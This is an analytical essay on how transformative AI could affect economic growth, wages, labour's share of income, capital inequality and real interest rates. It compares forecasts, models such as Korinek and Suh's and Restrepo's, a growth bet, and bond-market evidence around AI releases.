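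Those results are less representative than the size of the survey suggests, because only 3,259 people answered all five questions. The calculation excludes anyone who answered "not sure" to any of them, and these people may well expect something different from those with firm views. Some assumptions, such as how many new tasks AI creates for people, also come from the model, not the respondents. Someone who thinks AI will save a third of the time on many office tasks may never have considered whether the economy could grow at 5 per cent a year.

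### Other forecasts on the same scale

In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Several banks, consultancies and academic economists published similar figures around that time. Some people in the AI industry expect far more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested economic growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested 30 per cent.

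The table converts these views into approximate annual growth of American GDP, assuming growth of 2 per cent without AI.

| Source | Growth per year | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, early 2030s | 2.2% | Projection |
| Acemoglu | Below 2.4% | Estimate |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 3.5% | Estimate |
| American public, 2030 | 5.3% | Survey answers put through a model |
| Amodei | 10–15% | Personal expectation |
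| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, 2030 | 15.4% | Scenario without a probability |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | Personal expectation |
| McCluskey, by 2040 | At least 30% | Personal expectation |

Forecasters with lower figures mostly estimate how AI will affect a limited set of tasks. Those with the highest figures expect AI to do most or all human work, so they would reject the small values of m and d in the modest scenario. Averaging the table would make little sense, because a forecast of 3.5 per cent and one of 30 per cent mostly reflect different expectations about what AI will be able to do.

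Few of these forecasts include a probability, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who was right. If growth in 2030 were 4 per cent, someone who had called 15 per cent growth possible would not have been wrong.

### A bet on 15 per cent growth

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that American economic growth would reach 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll took the other side. Moll thinks even 10 per cent is extremely unlikely so soon.

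The bet's threshold, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), is met if real GDP per person in some quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. A recovery from a deep recession therefore wouldn't count. Nor would a change in how statisticians count the population, because only humans count as people under the terms.

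MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen staked $60,000 in total, and Moll and Ho staked $240,000. Each dollar on fast growth therefore wins four dollars if growth reaches the threshold. If p is the probability of that happening, the average gain per dollar staked is:

4 × p − 1 × (1 − p)

This is zero when p is 20 per cent. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bet on fast growth if they think its probability is above 20 per cent, and against it if they think it is lower. The odds show only that the five people's estimates probably lie on either side of 20 per cent, not that they agree on that figure.

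The break-even probability changes if a dollar is worth less in a boom. Most people gain less from an extra $1,000 when they are rich than when they are poor. If a dollar won in the boom is worth only a fraction v of a dollar lost without one, the bet breaks even when:

p = 1 / (1 + 4v)

Suppose that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If the boom raised the bettors' incomes by 15 per cent, the break-even probability would rise from 20 to 22 per cent, and if it doubled their incomes, to 33 per cent. Betting against fast growth also becomes more attractive, because Moll and Ho would have to pay only when they were richer. Both sides might therefore accept these odds even if all five people thought the probability was above 20 per cent.

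But a boom wouldn't necessarily make everyone richer. The winnings could be worth more than usual to someone who lost their job to AI, which would lower their break-even probability. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value would depend on how much good the charity could still do. The terms adjust the payments for inflation but not for these differences in value.

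Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would satisfy the terms, and MacAskill's side would win in 2030. They report growth as a change in logarithms, so their 15.4 per cent is almost 17 per cent as an ordinary percentage change, and adjusting for population growth would reduce it only slightly. In the substantial scenario, Moll's side would be well ahead in 2030, even though growth would be more than twice its usual rate.

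### Growth from building data centres

AI has already affected American GDP, mostly because companies are building the infrastructure for it. A new data centre counts as investment while it is under construction, whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) is a November review of the evidence by staff economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. They did most of the analysis in June and found a sharp rise in data-centre investment but only small effects on employment and productivity. A Chinese news report on the paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), gives many of its figures. Plans for new data centres came to more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. By the end of 2027, investment related to data centres could reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion,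 or over 2 per cent of GDP. According to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), the boom could require even more, at 3.6 per cent of GDP a year through 2032.

About half of the money spent on data centres goes on imports, especially computing equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $50 million on foreign equipment, investment rises by $100 million but American GDP rises by only $50 million, because GDP excludes goods produced abroad.

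The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI-related investment contributed 0.73 percentage points, or about a third of that growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The estimate covers software and power infrastructure as well as data centres and computers, and some of that spending would have happened without AI.

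*The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how large GDP would have been without the boom. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, found that construction had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 per cent.

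These results are compatible because they measure different things. The Federal Reserve economists added up the parts of one quarter's growth, expressed at an annual rate. Furman estimated the total effect on the size of the economy, allowing for side effects. When the economy is close to full employment, as it was, extra spending on data centres raises interest rates, which reduces other investment, such as house building. Counting data centres alone therefore overstates how much smaller the economy would be without them.

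Construction also raises growth only while spending is increasing. Carollo and colleagues cite estimates from the bank Morgan Stanley that investment by the largest cloud companies and their newer rivals will rise by 75 per cent, from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027, and then by 7 per cent, to $1.77 trillion in 2028. Spending would reach a record in 2028 but add much less to growth than in 2027. Shortages could also limit spending, since the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

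The boom has also made some goods more expensive. According to 金融界, consumer prices for a group of products including computers, video equipment and software rose nearly 8 per cent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 per cent a year over the previous three years. If AI makes firms much more productive, it should eventually lower their costs, but so far the price increases from building it are easier to see.

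### Growth from using AI

Many more people have started using AI, but most don't use it much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and that about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Only about 10 per cent of workers use it every day, according to 金融界. Other surveys put the share of firms using AI at between 58 and 78 per cent, because they word the question differently or give more weight to large firms.

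Firms that use AI often limit it to a few departments, such as marketing, finance or IT. Use in research and development is still fairly low, which matters because many forecasts of very fast growth depend on AI speeding up research.

In a survey reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives said that AI had made their firms more productive and that they expected larger gains. But the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived. Most seemed to come from new products and higher demand, not from lower costs.

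The figures for the whole economy show little effect from AI. Output per hour in American business rose by 2.2 per cent in 2025, but TFP grew by only 0.8 per cent. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of this improvement began before generative AI spread. Furman thinks a small effect is beginning to appear "if you squint", but calls the signs debatable.

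Korinek and colleagues' formula predicts a small effect for now. If AI has a part in 1.4 per cent of work and raises productivity on it by about 40 per cent, TFP should be about 0.3 per cent higher than without AI. Spread over several years, a gain of that size would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation. The weak productivity data therefore count against claims that AI has already transformed the economy, but they provide very little evidence about which of the three scenarios is coming.

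So far, building AI has contributed more to measured growth than using it. One quarter of fast growth, such as the 4.3 per cent annual rate Brown reported for the third quarter of 2026, is therefore poor evidence that AI is making firms more productive.

### What would move first

A lasting acceleration should appear in some statistics before others. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, group public data into stages, following the order in which earlier general-purpose technologies affected the economy. In this sequence, AI first becomes more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and finally productivity and employment change across the economy.

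Among the early measures, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete is doubling every several months, and investment is booming. Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a period of construction, not yet a broad change in how the economy works. More investment would be weak evidence that such a change is coming, because companies would also spend heavily if they overestimated future demand.

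The share of work that people do with AI would be a more useful early sign. Under Korinek and colleagues' assumptions, it would rise from 1.4 per cent today to about 2 per cent by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 per cent in the substantial one and 7 per cent in the extreme one. The main government survey of firms records whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, not how much of their work they do with it, so a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. Data on daily use, or on the share of tasks people do with AI, would be more informative.

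The next sign would be a widening gap in productivity growth between industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and information services, and those that use it little, such as construction. Productivity has grown faster in the first group, but Soto and colleagues find that this pattern has been fairly consistent over time, so AI probably didn't cause it. AI would be a more likely explanation if the gap widened for several years. The change could still be hard to see in the data, because statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue, which may fall when AI makes a service cheaper.

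AI may affect hiring before it affects layoffs. Early evidence suggests that firms exposed to AI have hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing existing staff, so job openings could fall and youth unemployment could rise while total unemployment stays low. But a weak economy can have the same effect, so these figures are hard to interpret without the productivity data.

TFP for the whole economy would change later, and a larger change would be clear sooner. Without AI, TFP would grow by about 1 per cent a year. In the extreme scenario, AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to that growth between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, and economists would probably notice the increase in the figures for 2027. AI would add about 0.4 points a year in the substantial scenario and about 0.1 in the modest one, so ordinary variation could hide the difference between those two for several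 more years.

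## What would happen to wages and to labour's share of income?

Fast growth would raise total income, but it would not necessarily raise wages. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, output is almost a third higher than it would be without AI, yet total labour income hardly changes. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If the labour share falls from 60 to 5 per cent, a tenfold rise in output per worker leaves the average wage 17 per cent lower, while a twentyfold rise leaves it 67 per cent higher.

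Economists who model near-complete automation mostly agree that the labour share would fall a long way. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect this once AI can do every essential task, and Trammell and Korinek find that only an unlikely special case avoids it. These economists disagree about whether output would rise enough to make up for the smaller share, so the effect on wages is much less certain.

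### Fewer tasks, scarcer workers

Automation affects pay in two ways. It takes over some tasks, so workers crowd into the rest, which lowers the value of each extra worker. But it also makes the remaining work more valuable, because what machines produce becomes plentiful. If bricks, beams and building plans become nearly free, people will want many more houses, and a shortage of builders will push up builders' pay.

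*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) combines both effects in one model. The next table applies the model's equations to an economy with ten machines for every worker. In this economy, a machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the number of machines stays the same.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
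|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Until machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks, wages rise even as labour's share of income falls. After that, wages drop by almost 80 per cent while output keeps rising. By the end, workers do some of the same tasks as machines, and their wage equals the cost of renting a machine.

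Building more machines can prevent the drop. If the number of machines doubles while automation advances from 70 to 80 per cent of tasks, the wage rises from 4.7 to 7.7 instead of falling to 3.7. Labour's share of income still falls, to 56 per cent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

### When wages fall outright

More machines do not by themselves lower the average wage. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once firms have bought enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills are different, the total wages of existing workers rise, though people in some occupations earn less.

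Wages fall if the range of tasks machines can do grows faster than the number of machines, as in the lower half of the table. They can also fall if better robots draw investment away from the equipment that people use. A haulage company that can buy self-driving lorries may stop replacing the lorries its drivers use, so the drivers produce less. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, a third of the income in the sector where people work goes to the owners of the equipment they use. Workers' wages rise only if the technology they work with improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

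Scarce natural resources are another possible cause, because machines and people both need them. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which 10 per cent of income goes to minerals or other fixed resources and automation continues at its ordinary historical pace. Wages peak after about ten years. After about 25 years, workers are no longer scarcer than machines and earn only what a machine earns. By contrast, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that if 5 per cent of income goes to land, better and more numerous machines still raise wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. The outlook is worse in Korinek and Suh's simulation because automation approaches 100 per cent of tasks, which makes machines and people interchangeable.

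### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. In line with Moravec's paradox, walking over rough ground needs far more computation than adding up a column of numbers. Their tasks are much smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. New jobs mostly recombine these small tasks, so they don't necessarily include anything that machines can't do.

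Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, much as computing power has. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, as the brain's finite computing capacity suggests, machines eventually do every task. If there is no limit, or if society reserves some tasks for people, some human work always remains.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
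|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

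Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can do. The 20 and 5 years are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in May 2023.

In both AGI scenarios, growth eventually settles at 18 per cent a year. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, a return of 50 per cent. Subtracting 10 points for depreciation and 4 for people's impatience leaves 36, and the growth rate is half of that because people prefer to spread their consumption over time. The parameters imply that the wage falls by almost two thirds, from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5 after the collapse. It then stays at 0.5 while output keeps growing.

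In the fourth scenario, wages take nine years to recover, which is a long wait for someone with a mortgage. They recover because some tasks still need people. Once the economy has built enough machines, workers are scarce again and their pay rises with output.

If some human work always remains, wages depend on the speed of automation. These figures come from Korinek and Suh's long-run formula and their own parameters:

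| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Stays above zero |
| 8% | 16% | Stays above zero |
| 12% | 12% | Falls towards zero |
| 15% | 6% | Falls towards zero |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse | Falls towards zero |

The limit is 18 per cent because the stock of machines can grow no faster than that each year. If it could grow by only 5 per cent a year, wages would collapse whenever automation went faster than that. The table also shows that wages can rise for ever while labour's share of income vanishes, so a vanishing share does not prove that workers are getting poorer.

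Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust, but they point out that the final level, and so the collapse, depends on an assumption that today's data can't test. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital can replace one worker in every automated task, in an economy that starts with 4.6 units per worker. If 4.6 units correspond to about $424,000, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for capital per American worker, a machine that replaces a worker would cost roughly $92,000. A version of the model in which it takes three units to replace a worker could fit the same data, and its final wage would be about 1.5, slightly above the starting level. Korinek and Suh also hold technology fixed in these scenarios, and they find that automated research would raise wages along with the return on capital.

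### Pay set by the price of computing power

Restrepo makes similar assumptions but reaches a more reassuring conclusion about wages. Once computing power can do all valuable work, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves. If renting enough computing power to do an accountant's job costs $50,000 a year, no firm will pay a human accountant more than that. But the accountant can still find work, because the computing power has other valuable uses.

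Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share approaches zero as computing power grows. This could happen quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software matched the brain's abilities and efficiency, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, virtual workers would match the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers in about seven years and outnumber them a hundred to one in under thirteen. In Restrepo's model, labour's share could then be no more than about 1 per cent. This calculation leaves out the robots needed for physical work, which would probably take longer to build.

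Restrepo also shows that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI. Workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already earn at least that much where they are. Some workers could still earn less than before, even if the total doesn't fall.

Restrepo's result seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's mainly because the two start from different points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power and in which human skill is the only scarce input. That corresponds to the top row of the first table, where the wage is 1. The wage in the bottom row is also 1, so Restrepo's guarantee holds there too. Korinek and Suh's collapse is a fall from the high wages in between, when machines are plentiful and workers are scarce.

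People today work with lorries, buildings and other equipment, and a zone without AI would need all of it. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the cost of using a unit of capital roughly triples, because automation gives capital more profitable uses than helping workers. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help increase the supply of many of them. His guarantee therefore offers little protection to someone whose current wage depends on cheap equipment.

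The two models also differ in what limits automation. Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly throughout the transition if the limit is computing power. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly, and they always drop for people whose last remaining task has just been automated. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios are closer to this second case, because machines gain abilities on a fixed schedule whether or not the economy has built enough machines.

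Wages could also keep growing in Restrepo's model if AI did scientific research. His equations imply that wages would grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 40 per cent if computing power grew by 30 per cent a year and β were 3 (β measures how much harder ideas get to find). Labour's share would still go to zero.

### Who owns the machines?

In the example at the start of this section, where output rises tenfold and wages fall by 17 per cent, income from capital rises almost 24-fold. Someone with an average wage and an average amount of capital would have ten times the income, while someone with only a wage would be poorer.

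The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated capital, each extra machine had fewer workers to operate it, so returns fell and wages rose. It argues that full automation would remove this correction, because machines would stay useful however many there were.

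Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Much of what poorer households own is housing, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

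Inequality could then keep widening. If one family's fortune grows by 12 per cent a year and another's by 10, the ratio of the first to the second grows about two and a half times in 50 years. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel conclude that little except a global, progressive tax on capital could contain this inequality. They later added that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

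Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent. Unless machines and people are perfectly interchangeable, reaching 100 per cent would require capital to accumulate for ever, and so to always earn more than investors require. Rapid progress makes that harder, because new AI hardware soon becomes obsolete. If hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return on top, it must earn more than 33 per cent. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income. Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would lower wages for as long as production still needed workers.

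Obsolescence matters, but it may only slow the process. If depreciation were 30 per cent, growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios would fall from 18 to 8 per cent a year. Capital would still accumulate without limit, because machines in those scenarios return 50 per cent. Even a capital share of 80 per cent would make ownership far more important than it is today.

Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep what they have. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, notes that the argument depends on an unstated assumption that the world would go on supporting human beings. Growiec and colleagues consider the possibility that autonomous AI systems control part of the economy. They point out that the country's people would have no more access to the income from that part of the economy than to profits paid to foreign owners.

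Even if machines could supply everyone with everything, people without capital, like the workers on Imas's island, would still need an income to buy what the machines made. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* questions whether ownership would matter at all in that case. The essay is more persuasive in doubting that property law as it stood in 2025 would survive such a change.

### Work that people want from people

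Stratechery also argues that people will keep earning money because "humans want humans". Some buyers will pay more for art, company or conversation because a person provides it. The essay notes that farming employed 81 per cent of American workers in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later, and that people moved into jobs nobody had imagined. However, those jobs went to people because machines couldn't do them. If machines could do everything, people would get new jobs only where buyers preferred human work.

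A preference for human-made goods and services wouldn't have to cover much of the economy to support the average wage. If labour receives 60 per cent of income today and output rises tenfold, wages hold steady as long as people spend 6 per cent of income on human work. If output rises a hundredfold, 0.6 per cent is enough. Erdil and Besiroglu guessed that this preference applies to 5 to 10 per cent of tasks, which would be near the 6 per cent needed in the first case and far above the 0.6 per cent needed in the second.

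Trammell and Korinek report that Korinek expects such demand to last in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They add that total spending on horses and sailing boats has not shrunk towards zero, although engines took over most of their work. But the spending on horses now supports far fewer of them, so the precedent is only partly encouraging. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything, if enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, were kept for people.

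Restrepo doubts that the preference is absolute. A patient may prefer a human therapist to today's software, but might choose differently if the software were always available, never tired and as good as the best therapists. If enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, its cost sets an upper limit on the therapist's pay. If some buyers would refuse a machine at any price, there is no such limit, and pay for that work could rise with the buyers' incomes. The gains might still be very uneven, because a few famous performers can perform for millions, while a childminder can look after only a few children at a time.

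## Do interest rates show that investors expect faster growth?

People who expect to be far richer in thirty years have less reason to save today, so borrowers would have to offer them a higher real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation). Long-term real rates, such as those on thirty-year government bonds, should therefore reflect how much growth investors expect from AI.

American real interest rates have risen by about a percentage point in the past year and are close to their highest since 2008. They are still far below what standard theory would predict if investors were sure of growth of 15 or 30 per cent a year. This gap is weaker evidence against such growth than it seems, because a modest chance of a boom has little effect on long-term rates and bond buyers may not expect to share in it.

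### Why people who expect to be rich save less

Suppose a household can lend one unit of consumption today and get back 1 + r units next year. Two things make next year's consumption worth less to it. People are impatient, so they discount the future at a rate ρ (rho). And if they will be richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to them. In the usual formula, a 1 per cent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by γ (gamma) per cent. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the household is just willing to lend when:

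1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

For small rates, this is approximately:

r = ρ + γg

Under the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus γ times expected growth. With γ at 1, someone who expects 15 per cent growth needs about $1.15 next year in return for giving up a dollar today, plus about a cent for impatience. If everyone tries to borrow because they expect to be richer, the rate rises until enough of them prefer to lend.

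The next table uses the approximate rule with ρ at 1 per cent.

| Expected growth per year | Real rate if γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 15% | 8.5% | 16% | 31% |

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that economists usually assume γ is between 0.5 and 5. If investors expect 15 per cent growth, any value in that range implies an interest rate far above today's.

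Uncertainty works in the other direction. People who don't know how rich they will be save more in case things go badly, because an extra dollar is worth most when they are poor. If v is the variance of growth, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v

If γ is 2 and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, roughly what an ordinary economy might have, the last term lowers the rate by less than 0.1 points. If AI raised expected growth from 2 to 4 per cent, the real rate would rise by 4 points. The standard deviation would have to reach about 14 points for uncertainty to cancel that increase.

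A risk of human extinction also raises interest rates, because lenders gain nothing from a loan if everyone dies before it is repaid. The risk has the same effect as greater impatience, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to ρ and therefore to r. Very high real rates alone would not be enough to tell whether investors expected faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

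### Small chances hardly move long bonds

Few investors would be certain of either outcome. Suppose they saw a 20 per cent chance that, within thirty years, AI would either kill everyone or make people so rich that a bond's repayment hardly mattered. A thirty-year bond would be as useful as before in the other 80 per cent of cases, so its price would fall by at most 20 per cent. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until repayment. Over thirty years, a 20 per cent fall in price adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yield.

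In general, if the probability is p and the bond matures in T years, the yield rises by at most −ln(1 − p) / T.

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before repayment | Largest rise in 10-year yield | Largest rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

This calculation assumes that investors' other expectations stay the same. Long-term yields are therefore a sensitive test of whether investors are nearly certain of a boom, but a poor test of whether they give it a moderate probability. If every bond trader thought a boom had a one-in-five chance, the break-even probability in MacAskill's bet, thirty-year yields might still look normal.

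### Do growth and real rates move together?

The Ramsey rule is useful for inferring investors' expectations only if it holds in practice, and economists have found that hard to test. Most bonds repay a fixed number of dollars, so researchers must subtract an estimate of expected inflation from the interest rate. Many earlier studies projected past inflation forward. Chow and colleagues point out that in September 2023 this method would have forecast American inflation of 3.7 per cent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 per cent.

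Instead, they mainly used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to be followed by faster GDP growth over the next ten to twenty years. They also used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth, and tended to rise when forecasters became more optimistic. A further test, based on news about valuable patents, suggested that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates.

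The British series starts in 1985 and the others in the 1990s, so each country has had only one or two separate twenty-year periods. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their data points overlap. Growth expectations in these countries were also never close to 15 per cent, so the evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size in a boom.

A June 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) again finds that medium-term real rates and growth rise together across countries. Earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship, but they used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. Over a year or two, a central bank can slow the economy by raising interest rates, which hides any effect of growth on rates. That problem should fade over longer periods.

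*AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, used this relationship to judge how soon investors expected transformative AI. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect the information available to investors.) Real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, so the essay concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. In the second case, anyone who recognized the mistake could profit by betting that real rates would rise.

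The argument works well against the view that investors were almost sure of explosive growth or extinction by the 2050s, but less well against the view that they gave those outcomes a 20 per cent chance, because that would have changed a thirty-year yield by at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Real yields in December 2026

Real yields have risen a lot since then. On 4 December 2026 the US government's ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 2.90 per cent, according to Federal Reserve data in Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026). The median since 2003 is 1.08 per cent. At a yield of 2.90 per cent, an investor pays about $75 for $100 of today's purchasing power in ten years' time.

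| Date | Real yield | Expected inflation | Ordinary 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | 2.54% | 2.61% | 5.15% |
| October 2023 | 2.49% | 2.49% | 4.98% |
| December 2025 | 1.85% | 2.26% | 4.11% |
| 4 December 2026 | 2.90% | 2.11% | 5.01% |

Over the past year, the ordinary yield rose by 0.90 percentage points and the real yield rose by 1.05, so fear of inflation does not explain the increase.

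A real yield of 2.9 per cent is close to what the Ramsey rule gives for 2 per cent growth, with ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1. This is weak evidence for the rule, because growth was also around 2 per cent when real yields were much lower. Other influences on yields are clearly large, so a change in yields is more informative than their level. If AI explained all of the past year's rise, the formula behind the earlier table would imply that investors' estimate of the chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years had risen from near zero to at least 10 per cent. Alternatively, investors might expect growth to be about a percentage point higher.

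Longer-term bonds give some information about when investors might expect growth to speed up. In August the American thirty-year real yield passed 3 per cent, 金融界 reported, when the ten-year real yield was around 2.4 per cent. Together these yields imply a real rate of a little over 3 per cent a year for the two decades after 2036. Investors who were confident of explosive growth in those decades would have demanded a much higher rate.

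Other explanations for the rise have nothing to do with expected growth. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) attributes it to the number of bonds that governments and AI companies are selling. In 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates now, even if the data centres never make anyone richer. The American government was also on course to borrow $1.9 trillion, or about 6 per cent of GDP.

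The economist Robin Brooks thinks government deficits affect yields much more than AI does. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats the fall in AI share prices in early November as a natural experiment. If the AI boom had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen when investors began to doubt the boom, but they barely moved. One week is a short test, and investors can lose confidence in AI companies' profits without changing their minds about growth in the 2030s. Still, real yields in Britain and Germany are also near their highest in more than a decade, and a fund manager quoted in an article carried by 金融界 said that defence, energy security and infrastructure matter more in Europe than spending on AI.

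A New York Fed model, which Vizer cites, attributes about 0.36 percentage points of the rise in the ordinary ten-year yield to the extra return investors want for tying up their money, and about 0.54 points to higher expected short-term rates. Investors could expect higher short-term rates because they expect faster growth, but also because they expect the central bank to try to control inflation.

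### Yields around thirty AI releases

Many things affect yields, so it makes sense to look at days when investors learn something about AI and little else that is systematically related to bonds. Andrews and Farboodi did this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they compare yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it, and then make the same comparison at 30 trading days.

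Yields on some bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. It appeared in both ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds, and the statistical evidence for it was strongest for longer-term ones. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders already had access to the model. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week early.

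To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as there were real releases. After adjusting for having tested many bonds, they found that a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time for the shorter window and 13 per cent for the longer one.

They then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer after 17 releases and further away after 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases after which the date moved closer. The probability of a fall that large occurring by chance was below 1 per cent for the shorter window and 4 per cent for the longer one. Investors therefore seem to have responded to what the releases revealed about AI, not just to the fact that there was a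 release.

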